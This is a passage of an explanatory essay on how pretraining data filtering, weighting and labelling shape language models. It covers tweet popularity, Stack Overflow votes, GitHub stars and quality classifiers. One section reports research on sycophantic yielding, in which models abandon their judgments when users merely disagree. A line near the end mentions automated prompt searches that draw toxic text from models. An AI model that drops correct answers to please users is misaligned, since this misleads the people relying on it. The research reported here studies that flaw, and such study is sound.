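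Popular tweets must differ from unpopular ones in some other way that affects training. Xing and colleagues found that the short popular tweets contained more anger and negative feeling than the control tweets, and that their share of words such as "I" and "my" was about four times as high. The two groups differed in both length and popularity, so these comparisons don't show which difference caused the harm. Popular tweets may also cover different subjects and come from different people, such as celebrities who can get 500 likes for almost anything.

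The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a selection effect can change what a model learns, but it doesn't show that likes made anyone write worse.

An ordinary quality filter might not catch short popular tweets. GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets into junk and high quality, with exaggerated claims and clickbait counted as junk, and its labels had a correlation of only 0.065 with popularity in the first version of the paper. Training Llama 3 8B on the tweets labelled junk lowered its ARC score from 76.6 to 67.7, a smaller drop than the short popular tweets caused. When high-quality tweets made up 20 percent of the training mixture, the score was 77.6.

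### How much damage any further training does

Further training can damage a finished chat model regardless of the text used. Xing and colleagues measured this effect in Llama 3 8B by training it on ordinary web text and randomly chosen tweets instead of their two groups.

| Text used for further training | ARC with reasoning | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long unpopular tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 |
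| Ordinary web text | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 |

The model's ARC score fell by more than 10 points after training on ordinary web text, so half of its 20-point drop after training on short popular tweets may have had little to do with tweets. The fairest way to measure the harm from selecting short popular tweets is to compare them with random tweets. Training on the short popular tweets led to scores 9.6 points lower on ARC and 5.4 points lower on RULER than training on random ones.

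Models trained on random tweets did much worse on RULER than models trained on web text, even though few of those tweets were popular. Tweets with more than 500 reactions made up only 2.9 percent of the tokens in the whole collection. Most of the damage must therefore have a cause other than popularity, and the tweets' shortness is an obvious candidate. A developer who removed only the popular tweets from an archive would probably see little improvement on long texts.

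The results also depend on the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the model. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap between the two main groups on RULER shrank from 18.7 to 4.3 points, but the gap on ARC without step-by-step reasoning hardly changed, from 4.6 to 4.1. A larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, also lost about 5 points on the same ARC test after training on the short popular tweets. The team reports no control group for this model, so some of the loss could be general damage from further training.

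Xing and colleagues tried to repair Llama 3 8B after its training on short, popular tweets. They increased the number of instruction examples from 5,000 to about 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original model on ARC with reasoning and 9 points below on RULER. Training on more web text or on the long tweets helped less.

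This is weak evidence about whether post-training would remove such habits from a normal model. The examples came from Alpaca, a general-purpose collection from 2023, and the companies that release models use far more varied post-training. Unusually, these models were already assistants before they were trained on the tweets. In a pretraining corpus, the tweets would be mixed with trillions of other tokens. Xing and colleagues say they weren't trying to imitate pretraining, and that their ratios of junk to control text are doses rather than estimates of what the internet contains.

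The results are more relevant to a developer who updates a finished model with a stream of new social media posts. But all the additional checks are on tweets and come from the original team, which warns that longer discussions on a site such as Reddit could have quite different effects.

### Yielding to users

A habit can also come from a later stage of training than the one a developer suspects. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) traced one habit from early pretraining to the released model. They studied yielding, in which a model changes its answer because a user disagrees, without receiving new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints, or saved copies of models, from 30 lineages, each of which is the series of checkpoints from a model's early training to its release.

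In a typical trial, the model reads a short story and judges whether the narrator acted wrongly. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first answer themselves so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. They run each story twice, once with "wrong" as the first answer and once with "acceptable". The user then states the opposite opinion, asks something like "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark, and the model judges the narrator again.

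The neutral remark is essential because models often change their answers for no reason. The team's main measure is

yielding = chance of changing the answer after an opposing opinion − chance of changing it after a neutral remark.

At the end of its first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B had a 46 percent chance of changing its answer after a neutral remark and a 70 percent chance after an opposing opinion. Its yielding score, the difference between the two, was therefore 0.24.

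In most lineages, yielding appeared before post-training, but not always at the same point. Olmo 3 7B's score jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when its developers introduced data containing instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first available checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B scored only 0.10 at the end of pretraining and rose to 0.27 when its developers trained it on example conversations. Between the end of pretraining and release, the typical lineage's score changed by 0.11, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

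The jump in Olmo 3 may partly reflect a growing ability to follow a conversation. Huang and Cai saw the jump when they labelled the speakers simply "User" and "Assistant". In the model's own chat format, the early checkpoints failed a basic comprehension test, so they could not make a comparison. The timing also differs somewhat in an anonymous study they describe, in which models rarely abandoned their own correct answers when simply challenged before post-training, but did so afterwards.

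### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can yield equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai recorded how much each checkpoint yielded on each of 240 stories, then tested how well this pattern predicted the pattern in the released model. They first made a prediction using only how each checkpoint behaved without pressure, because some answers are easy to dislodge anyway. They then added its pattern of yielding and calculated

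improvement = 1 − (prediction error with the pattern / prediction error without it).

An improvement of 0 means that the earlier pattern was no help, and 1 means that it predicted the final pattern perfectly.

At the end of pretraining, the median improvement across 29 lineages was 0.03, and the highest was 0.31. Most of the final pattern formed in post-training. The team examined six released models whose post-training included both example conversations and preference pairs. For yielding to a stated opinion, the checkpoint after preference training gave an improvement of 0.85 to 0.98. Models that started from the same pretrained model but had different post-training gave at most 0.44.

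In the peanut story, an opposing opinion affected two models very differently, even though both started from Llama 3.1 8B. The chance that the model would change its answer rose from 12 to 94 percent for Hermes-3 and from 49 to 60 percent for Meta's own chat model.

The researchers found much the same with factual claims adapted from TruthfulQA. For the two main versions of Olmo 3 7B, the checkpoint after preference training gave an improvement of 0.93, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 for the model at the end of pretraining. This measure includes several kinds of pressure.

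Some models keep more of their earlier pattern. Five versions of Olmo 3 7B went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without example conversations or preference pairs. For these, the model at the end of pretraining gave an improvement of 0.33 to 0.94. The earlier training text could therefore have much more influence on which questions these models yield on.

### Blaming or clearing web text

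An assistant that gives up a correct medical answer as soon as the user objects may have learned to do so from forum text, in which people often win votes by agreeing with the crowd. If the model already yielded before post-training, post-training didn't create the habit, but instruction data used earlier in training could have. In Olmo 3 7B, yielding jumped when instruction data was added, rather than during the long first stage of training on web text.

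The timing also doesn't fully rule out forum text as a cause. Olmo 3's midtraining mix also included Reddit posts rewritten as quiz questions, and its developers changed several things when midtraining began. Huang and Cai say their method can show when a change happened but can't isolate the ingredient that caused it. To isolate the ingredient, a developer would have to repeat the start of midtraining twice, once without the instruction data and once without the Reddit questions.

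If the developer wants to know why the assistant yields on this medical question in particular, the post-training data is the best place to start. Some of that data may also come from rewarded text. If a preference pair marks the more popular forum answer as better, votes influence training again, at the stage that does most to determine where a model yields. A developer who checked only the pretraining corpus would miss this influence.

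Pretraining may still leave traces that don't show up in a model's answers. When Huang and Cai added measurements of the Olmo 3 models' internal activity at the end of pretraining, their predictions of the final pattern improved by a further 0.07 for the 7B models and 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32B ones. Unrelated models also provided a little of this information, so some of it was not specific to the lineage. The improvement also doesn't mean that the released models used the information.

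Yielding is a different problem from having learned a popular mistake. Because Huang and Cai wrote the first answer in each trial, their results can't show which mistakes a model would make by itself, or whether post-training would correct them. To trace the bad advice about certificates, a developer would have to ask each checkpoint the question without supplying an answer first. If the model recommends turning off the check at the end of pretraining but not after post-training, then post-training has changed its answer to that question. The model may still give the old advice when someone asks in different words.

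## Choosing a filter

A developer who doesn't want a model to recommend turning off certificate checks can try to keep that advice out of the corpus. The bluntest way is to drop the whole platform that hosts it. A vote threshold removes individual posts with low scores, while a quality classifier ranks pages by their wording, regardless of votes. The developer can also keep everything and hope the model learns from the good text despite the bad.

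### Dropping a platform

Dropping a platform makes sense when its good posts can't practically be told from its bad ones. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, nearly meets this condition because its votes carry almost no information about quality. Dropping a platform takes almost no work, and nobody can get around it by buying votes.

Dropping a whole platform also removes all its useful text. An overall test score may not reveal the loss, because most tests cover subjects that many other sites explain. The loss is more likely to show up in questions about rare faults and obscure error messages, which people may have discussed on only one forum. Before dropping a platform, a developer should write some test questions about the subjects it covers best.

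A platform's text can also enter the training data through a web crawl. Deleting a Reddit archive leaves the Reddit pages in the crawl, and the DataComp-LM classifier heavily favours those pages. To exclude them, the developer also has to block Reddit's addresses in the crawl, though copies on other sites will still get through.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how well small experiments predict larger ones. The team trained models on 25 corpora, including versions of Dolma with and without Reddit, and released the models, so anyone can compare the two versions. Ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models predicted the better of two corpora for 1-billion-parameter models about 80 percent of the time, using roughly 2 percent of the computation. The effect of a single platform may be too small to detect this way. Reddit supplied only about 3 percent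 of the original Dolma, and scores on most tasks could vary with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points when the team repeated a large run on the same corpus.

### What a vote threshold removes

Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments, of which 700 are accurate. A vote threshold keeps 40 percent of the accurate comments (280) and 35 percent of the inaccurate ones (105). This raises the share of accurate comments from 70 percent to 72.7 percent but discards 61.5 percent of all comments. Of the discarded comments, 68.3 percent are accurate, almost the same share as among those kept.

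Let P be the share of comments that are accurate before filtering, and let r be the pass rate of inaccurate comments divided by the pass rate of accurate ones. The accuracy of the kept text is

P / (P + (1 − P)·r).

Here r is 0.35/0.40 = 0.875. If r is 1, the filter discards text without changing the accuracy of what remains, and if r is above 1, the remaining text is less accurate than the original.

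| Filter | Accurate comments that pass | Inaccurate comments that pass | Accuracy of kept text | Comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 40% | 35% | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| Better separation | 40% | 10% | 90.3% | 69.0% |
| Light filter | 90% | 60% | 77.8% | 19.0% |
| Voters prefer errors | 35% | 40% | 67.1% | 63.5% |

The light filter keeps more than twice as much text as the original threshold, and that text is more accurate, because the filter better separates accurate comments from inaccurate ones. A stricter threshold does not by itself improve accuracy. If a much higher threshold passed 4 percent of the accurate comments and 3.5 percent of the inaccurate ones, the kept text would still be 72.7 percent accurate, but the threshold would remove 96 percent of the comments.

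In the Stack Overflow security answers that Fischer and colleagues labelled, askers had accepted about 38 percent of the secure answers and 37 percent of the insecure ones, so r is close to 1. A developer who kept only accepted answers would lose about 62 percent of the text and barely improve its security. Keeping only answers by users with at least 20,000 points works better, with an r of about 0.63. It raises the secure share from 55 to 66 percent but discards 85 percent of the answers.

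The original threshold's 5-point gap in pass rates is also too small to detect in a sample of a few hundred comments. Experts would need to check around 1,700 comments to reduce the margin of error to 5 points. A threshold is failing if the comments it discards are about as accurate as the ones it keeps.

### Filtering code by stars

The best-known test of a popularity filter is several years old and used models that are very small by current standards. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript code from GitHub. Earlier developers had used stars as a sign of quality, so the team compared a model trained on all the code with one trained only on files from projects with at least 5 stars.

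The star filter made the model worse. The share of programming problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts, as judged by hidden tests, fell by 3 to 6 percent in all three languages. In another test, the share of missing lines of code it filled in exactly fell from 64 to 54 percent in Java, from 61 to 57 percent in JavaScript and from 42 to 37 percent in Python.

The filter had cut the code from 268 gigabytes to 83. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the one with filtered code was trained on each file about three times as often. Repetition could explain some of the damage, but the gap appeared early in training, before repetition should have mattered much. Ben Allal and colleagues concluded that the remaining code was also less useful.

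One reason may be that users give stars to whole projects, while the model learns from individual files. A popular project can contain dull configuration files, and a student's unstarred project can contain a clean sorting algorithm. More than 40 percent of the files came from projects with no stars. Many of those projects had probably never had an audience, so the filter partly selected for publicity.

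The Dolma team seems to have found the opposite. It compared a basic set of rules for cleaning code with a larger set that also removed projects with few or no stars, files with too few or too many comments, and HTML files with a low ratio of code to text. The larger set of rules gave lower loss on code and better test results.

The two findings are compatible because the Dolma team tested the extra rules together. If the star rule lowered the score by 2 points and the other rules raised it by 4, the full set would still raise it by 2. This is plausible because Ben Allal and colleagues found that a filter based on comments slightly improved results on most of their code-writing tests. To settle the question, someone would have to train one model on data filtered with all of Dolma's rules and another on data filtered with all of them except the star rule.

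*OpenCoder* (2024) supports the earlier result. It compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on unfiltered code and the other on code filtered, again, by a minimum of 5 stars. The model trained on unfiltered code did better, but the other had a lower training loss. The paper interprets this as a sign that the starred code was of higher quality but less varied. The lower training loss is weak evidence of quality, because each model's loss was measured on its own training text, and uniform code is easier to predict whether or not it is good. The evidence for reduced variety is stronger, because a map of the code's content showed that the filter had changed the distribution considerably.

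Some developers have moved to much lighter filters that ignore popularity. For *Seed-Coder* (2025), a language model rated sample files from 0 to 10, and the developers trained a smaller model on those ratings to score all the GitHub code. They removed only about the lowest-rated 10 percent, which left roughly a trillion tokens in 89 programming languages. The cut-off was a deliberate compromise between quality and variety, much like the light filter in the table above.

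These results concern code, and a star is not quite the same as an upvote on an answer. But the experiment with short popular tweets also showed that selecting for popularity could harm a model. Given both findings, the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to filter by popularity.

### What a quality classifier improves

There is good evidence that quality classifiers raise test scores, but it is less clear what else they improve. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on several sets of "good" examples, including one that combined OpenHermes with Explain Like I'm Five. They used each classifier to select web pages at several levels of strictness, then trained 350-million-parameter models on the selections.

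Stricter selection generally raised the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. But the models usually got better at predicting the good examples only up to a point, and then got worse. With two of the sets of good examples, the strictest selection produced models that predicted those examples less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages. If the ARC-Easy scores had risen because the selected pages resembled the good examples, the models should also have kept getting better at predicting those examples.

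The explanation lies in what the classifier compares. It ranks a page by the ratio

probability of such a page among the good examples / probability of such a page on the ordinary web.

Suppose short conversational answers make up 10 in every 1,000 good examples and 20 in every 1,000 ordinary pages, while step-by-step explanations make up 4 in every 1,000 good examples and 1 in every 1,000 ordinary pages. Conversational answers are more common than explanations among the good examples, but they are half as common there as in ordinary pages, while explanations are four times as common. A strict filter that compares these rates will therefore keep the explanations and discard the conversational answers, even though a developer included such answers in the good examples.

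Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one set of good examples into ten groups by classifier score. As selection became stricter, the models kept improving on the top group but became much worse at predicting the bottom one, so the classifier had in effect filtered the good examples too. Such filtering can be an advantage. When the team built a very large "good" set and used a classifier to select pages that resembled it, a model trained on the top 1 percent scored 53.8 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for a model trained directly on the good set.

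Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that such a filter is mainly useful for removing bad text, and they advise against using it to select a tiny "golden" subset. They also tested whether the score measures quality more generally. When they made text worse by shuffling the words in some documents, models trained on cleaner versions often predicted the messier versions better than models trained on those versions did. Training on text with higher classifier scores gave no such general advantage. The score therefore seems to measure how well a page suits common tests, which is useful but isn't evidence that the page is accurate.

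A classifier's failure can be hard to see because the headline scores go up. It is more likely to show up as a rising loss on held-out text of a kind the developer wants, or as a subject that almost vanishes from the selected pages. When Nait Saada and colleagues used mathematical pages as the classifier's examples of good text, very strict selection lowered the ARC-Easy score, probably because the selected pages were too specialized.

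A single score also mixes properties that matter for different purposes. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) started with an Amazon corpus that an ensemble of classifiers had divided into 200 tiers. Developers would normally train mainly on the top tier. The team took the next nine tiers and kept only pages that assumed some education, involved several steps of reasoning and contained information that wouldn't go out of date. 10.3 percent of the text passed.

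Models trained on this text had 13.7 percent lower loss on the answers to two sets of programming problems than models trained on the whole top tier. Their loss was 10.9 percent lower on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but slightly higher on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. After the same filtering, even text from tiers 150 to 190 did better than the top tier on programming. Among the filters the team tried, strict ones generally worked better for mathematics, while broad ones kept more general knowledge.

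A filter that requires lasting information could easily let obsolete forum answers through. The team's definition of lasting content includes how-to guides, and an answer about a function that no longer exists may read just like one. These labels describe the kind of page, so someone still has to check whether its instructions work.

### Keeping everything

All these filters remove something a model could have learned from. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether filtering is still worthwhile when a developer has plenty of computing power but limited text. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

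| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
| Full DataComp-LM process, including its classifier | 2.1% |

The team trained models of different sizes on each version, going through the text many times, to find the best result each version could give regardless of how much compute it took. They measured the models' loss on three other collections: general web pages, educational pages and texts written by AI.

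Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on text from any of the four looser filters, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text gave better results than all five filtered versions once training had gone on long enough. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text had the best result. Results on three question-and-answer tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

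The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, far too few for a large model, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DataComp-LM text, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The unfiltered text still gave better results.

Larger models even benefited when the team added documents whose words were in random order. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these mixtures than with the original sample alone. When the shuffled documents outnumbered the original ones by eight to one, the model was still behind at the end of training, but it was improving. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so the model can learn that the two are connected.

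Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle bad text with parts that don't interfere with what it learns from good text, while a small model has to use the same parts for both. They proved a version of this for a much simpler kind of model. If that model can identify which of several tasks it has been given and has enough capacity for all of them, adding a useless task does no harm, but with less capacity, the tasks compete for it.

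These experiments used far less text than a real corpus contains, so the team also measured how the result changed with larger samples. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text beat the RefinedWeb version, about three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. The team extrapolated to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens and predicted that unfiltered text would do better at around 10^30 arithmetic operations.

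That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 operations they estimate for the largest training runs, and ten times the amount projected by 2030 in a forecast they cite. Two ways of extrapolating gave similar answers, but both extend the trend by a factor of 24,000 from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. The prediction also covers only the RefinedWeb rules. It gives reason to expect the best filters to become looser as computing power grows, but the figure could be far off.

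### False text that looks like good text

Shuffled words and random strings do little harm because a large model can recognize them and make different predictions when it sees them. Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false statements, which matters a great deal for rewarded text. They expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. A false answer in clear, confident English has no obvious feature that the model could use to treat it differently.

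A larger model doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier example about certificate checks, a model best predicts the forum's mix of answers by giving the bad advice a probability of 80 percent. That figure doesn't depend on the model's size, and more computing power only helps the model get closer to it.

Reward schemes can produce this kind of text, as the popular answers about certificates show. A classifier trained on popular explanations will probably also score it highly.

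The team argues that such text is rare in Common Crawl. They searched for documents related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge whether each one supported the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. In astronomy, the figures were 2.03 and 0.14. But the team chose subjects with unusual keywords, which made the search easier, and most writers on these subjects copy from textbooks. Among the Stack Overflow security answers, secure ones outnumbered insecure ones by only 1.2 to 1.

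Mohri and colleagues also derived a formula for how much a filter helps when a model's answer reflects the share of similar training texts that are correct. In the notation used for the vote threshold, filtering reduces the loss by

−log(P + (1 − P)·r).

This is above 0 only when r is below 1, so the test for a vote threshold applies to any filter. The formula also suggests where checking documents is worth the money. A perfect filter has an r of 0. If we count only the documents that support or contradict an answer, P is about 0.92 for medical genetics, and a perfect filter would reduce the loss by 0.08. For the security answers, P is 0.55, and the reduction would be 0.60, more than seven times as large. A developer who keeps nearly everything else may still have good reason to pay experts to check security code.

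If keeping all the text fails, the model gives fluent, popular answers that are wrong, and training a larger model on the same text doesn't correct them. A low overall loss doesn't rule this out, because false answers make up a tiny part of the text used to measure it.

### When computing power is limited

Most developers have more text than they can train on. A developer who can train on 100 billion tokens and has a crawl of 10 trillion will leave out 99 percent of it, so they might as well keep the better part. Mohri and colleagues agree that filtering remains important in this situation. In their experiments, unfiltered text gave the worst results when computing power was low.

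A common estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × tokens. One pass through Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, which is 4 million times less than 10^30. Because of this gap, the no-filter result doesn't justify giving up filtering for a general web corpus at that scale.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that quality filters improved most types of question answering by 1 to 6 percent, even though they reduced the amount and variety of training text. The gains were hard to predict from the text's apparent quality. Questions on academic and biomedical subjects benefited most, although the quality classifier had ranked academic and biomedical text among the worst. Filtering out toxic text produced models that wrote less abuse but were worse at recognizing it.

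Nait Saada's and Mohri's findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Even with a stricter filter, Nait Saada and colleagues always had enough text to train without repeating any, whereas Mohri and colleagues deliberately made text scarce and repeated it. Computing power matters mainly in relation to the amount of text, and the balance can differ within one project. A developer may have more web pages than it can train on but only a few hundred million tokens about a particular programming language. It then makes sense to filter the web pages strictly, but the developer may need every usable answer about the language.

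In the table below, "scarce" computing power means the developer can train on only a fraction of the available text. "Plentiful" means the developer can train a large enough model with several passes through all of it. The suggestions are starting points for a trial, since researchers have tested few of these combinations directly.

| Computing power | Platform or text | Purpose | Filter to try first | Sign that it is failing |
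|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Web crawl | General knowledge | A classifier with a fairly loose cut-off | Whole subjects almost disappear |
| Scarce | Web crawl | Mathematics and programming | Strict filters on several properties, such as reasoning and lasting value | General knowledge gets worse |
| Scarce | Question-and-answer archive | Accurate everyday answers | A vote threshold, only for topics where a checked sample gives an r well below 1 | Discarded answers are as accurate as kept ones |
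| Either | Answers with faults that readers can't see, such as security code | Safe advice | Expert checks or programs that test the code, with votes ignored | Confident answers that experts reject |
| Either | GitHub projects | Programming | Removal of duplicates and the worst files, with no minimum number of stars | Poor results on unusual tasks |
| Either | Sites where votes are mostly absent, automated or bought | General use | Drop the platform, unless experts can check the text itself | Worse answers on subjects that only this site covers |
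| Scarce | Short, popular social media posts | Updating a finished model | Drop most of them, or keep them to a small share of the mixture | The model skips its reasoning or handles long texts badly |
| Either | Comments that include abuse | Recognizing abuse | Keep the abusive text | The model starts to write abuse itself |
| Plentiful | Web crawl or a small specialist archive | Broad knowledge | Keep nearly everything except duplicates and known falsehoods | Popular mistakes that persist in larger models |

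## Weighting, labelling and rewriting text, and testing the result

A developer who keeps most of a corpus still has to decide how much each part should count. The developer can repeat a page to give it more weight, add a label indicating what kind of text it is, or use another model to rewrite it before training. None of these methods requires discarding text, but each can increase the influence of a forum's mistakes.

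### Choosing topic shares with small models

The Olmo 3 team decided how much text to take from each topic by training many small models on different mixtures. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and tests its parts.

Ettinger and colleagues used about five small models per topic, or 120 for the 24 web topics. Each model had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens, with its own random mixture of topics centred on the topics' shares of the raw data. By the usual estimate, training all 120 takes about 6.5 × 10^19 operations, roughly a four-thousandth of what a 7-billion-parameter model needs for one pass through the corpus.

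Models this small mostly guess on multiple-choice tests, so the team measured how likely they found the correct answer. The measure, bits per byte, is

−log2(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes.

If a model gives a 20-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 2^−10, it scores 10/20 = 0.5. Lower scores are better.

For each test, the team then fitted a formula that predicts the score from the topic shares. These formulas let the team estimate scores for mixtures it had never trained on and search for the one with the best average.

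The amount of text available also limited the search. The team avoided repeating any topic more than about four to seven times. With a limit of seven, a topic with 50 billion tokens can supply at most 350 billion tokens, or 5.8 percent of a 6-trillion-token corpus, however useful it is.

For web text, the chosen mixture contained much more science, mathematics and software development than the raw data. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, it improved the average score by 0.056 bits per byte. Scores got worse on 13 of 54 tasks, but none by more than 0.035.

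The best mixture depends on which tests a developer chooses. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the search with different goals, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each result. The scores below are in bits per byte.

| Goal of the mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (shares as in the raw data) | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
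| Mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| All three | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

These tests don't measure whether a model repeats popular mistakes or sounds overconfident. A topic full of rewarded but inaccurate answers can therefore gain weight, as long as training on its text improves test scores. A developer who cares about false beliefs has to include questions about them in the search.

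Developers often add and revise sources, and recalculating every source's share each time takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues' method lets a developer freeze the relative shares of the unchanged sources and recalculate only the rest. After five rounds of changes, this kept 95 percent of the improvement from a full recalculation and needed 74 percent fewer small models. The method works less well when the new source affects scores on the same tests as the frozen ones, as might happen when a developer adds a programming forum to a corpus that already contains a lot of code.

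### Repeating the best-scored pages

To choose pages within each topic, the Olmo 3 team sorted them by its quality classifier's score, dropped the bottom 40 percent, and repeated the rest according to a curve that rises with the score. The steepest curves repeat the top 5 percent seven times.

A simplified case shows how much this changes. Take 100 equal units of text, drop the lowest 40, keep the next 55 once and repeat the top 5 seven times. The corpus then has 55 + 35 = 90 units, and the top 5 supply 35 of them, or 39 percent. Without the repetition, they would supply 5 of 60, or 8 percent. (The real curve rises gradually, so pages just below the top also appear more than once.)

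Repetition multiplies any bias in the score. Suppose the classifier favors confident answers without caveats, and these answers make up 40 percent of the lowest-scoring 40 units, 50 percent of the middle 55 and 80 percent of the top 5.

| Text | Units of answers without caveats | Total units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 47.5 | 100 | 47.5% |
| Lowest 40 dropped | 31.5 | 60 | 52.5% |
| Lowest 40 dropped, top 5 repeated seven times | 55.5 | 90 | 61.7% |

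Dropping the low-scoring text raises the share by 5 points, and repeating the top text adds another 9. The classifier's scores are the same throughout, but the curve gives them almost three times as much effect on the share as the filter alone does.

The effect on a single claim can be larger. If one top-tier page gives a wrong answer and three middle-tier pages give the right one, the wrong answer makes up a quarter of the text before weighting. After weighting, there are seven copies of the wrong answer and three of the right one, so the wrong answer makes up 70 percent.

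A gentler curve reduces the problem while keeping the same amount of text. In the simplified case, a developer could drop only the lowest 20 units and include the top 5 three times, which also gives 90 units. If the 20 units that the steeper curve would have dropped resemble the rest of the lowest tier, the share of text without caveats is 52.8 percent, and the top 5 make up 17 percent of the corpus.

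The evidence for some repetition is good. Ettinger and colleagues compared their curve with four plain filters by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens selected in each way. The curve scored 1.000 bits per byte on question answering, 0.740 on mathematics and 0.719 on code, where lower is better. The best scores from any of the filters were 1.031, 0.843 and 0.880. Combining the curve with the chosen topic shares worked better than using either alone.

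These gains aren't evidence that the top pages are more accurate. Before repeating any of them, a developer could ask specialists to check 200 of them and 200 pages from the middle tier for errors. If the two samples have similar error rates, repeating the top pages will not make the corpus more accurate, and a lower limit on repetition is safer.

Popularity can also enter the weights through copying. Ettinger and colleagues cite research finding that pages with more copies on the web tended to be of higher quality. They removed the copies anyway, so that what they repeated would depend only on their own scores. Keeping the copies would have given extra weight to whatever people had copied most, which on some subjects could well be a popular myth.

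### Training with quality labels

Labelling lets a model learn from poor text without learning to imitate it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports the classic experiment. It is now mainly of historical interest because its models were tiny, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

In one task using a method called conditional training, a program estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The team put a "good" marker before sentences whose probability was below a threshold and a "bad" marker before the others, then trained the model on all of them. To generate text with the finished model, the team supplied the good marker first.

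Text generated by the model trained with labels had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without them. Labels also helped limit personal information, such as email addresses. The labelled model produced 1.3 such items per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for the best model that got this kind of feedback only in the second half of its training. Korbak and colleagues concluded that using feedback from the beginning is better than letting a model learn unwanted behaviour and then trying to remove it.

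Labelling text is not always better than filtering it out, especially for code. Filtering reduced unwanted text almost as well as labelling in most cases, and did better at making Python code follow a style guide. On a test of whether code works, filtering was the only method that caught up with ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts. But on two of the three tasks, filtering moved the model's general behaviour further from GPT-3's than labelling did, and the team used this difference as a sign of lost ability.

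Labelling also doesn't make a model safe against people who try to get bad text from it. The team used another model to search for prompts that would do this. The labelled model did better than the ordinary one on toxicity and personal information, but its results kept getting worse through all ten rounds.

### Training with source names

A label can also tell the model where a text comes from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) began each document with the name of its website for the first 90 percent of training. The model saw the name but did not have to predict it. For the last 10 percent, they left the names out so that the model would get used to plain text. Without this last step, a model trained with names scored 28.8 on a set of science questions when tested without names, compared with 42.7 for a model that had never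 seen any.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7 after training on the same amount of text, and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The team had the resources for only one run of each, but it found gains with three corpora and with models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues could also steer the finished model by putting a website's name before a question. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7 with no name, 60.9 after the name of a trivia site, and 53.6 after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented names also worked, such as one for a fact-quiz site. The model had apparently learned associations with the words in a name as well as with particular sites.

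But names don't have to mean anything to speed up training. The team got similar benefits after replacing them with meaningless codes, and concluded that they mainly serve to group documents from the same source. A model could then learn that a forum's answers have something in common, even if they aren't labelled as good or bad.

Later results are mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Adding each page's full address raised the average score on nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8 with five worked examples before each question, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 without examples. The team could not reproduce Gao's results with its own data and tests. Labelling each page with a rounded score for educational value gave an average of 46.6, no better than without labels.

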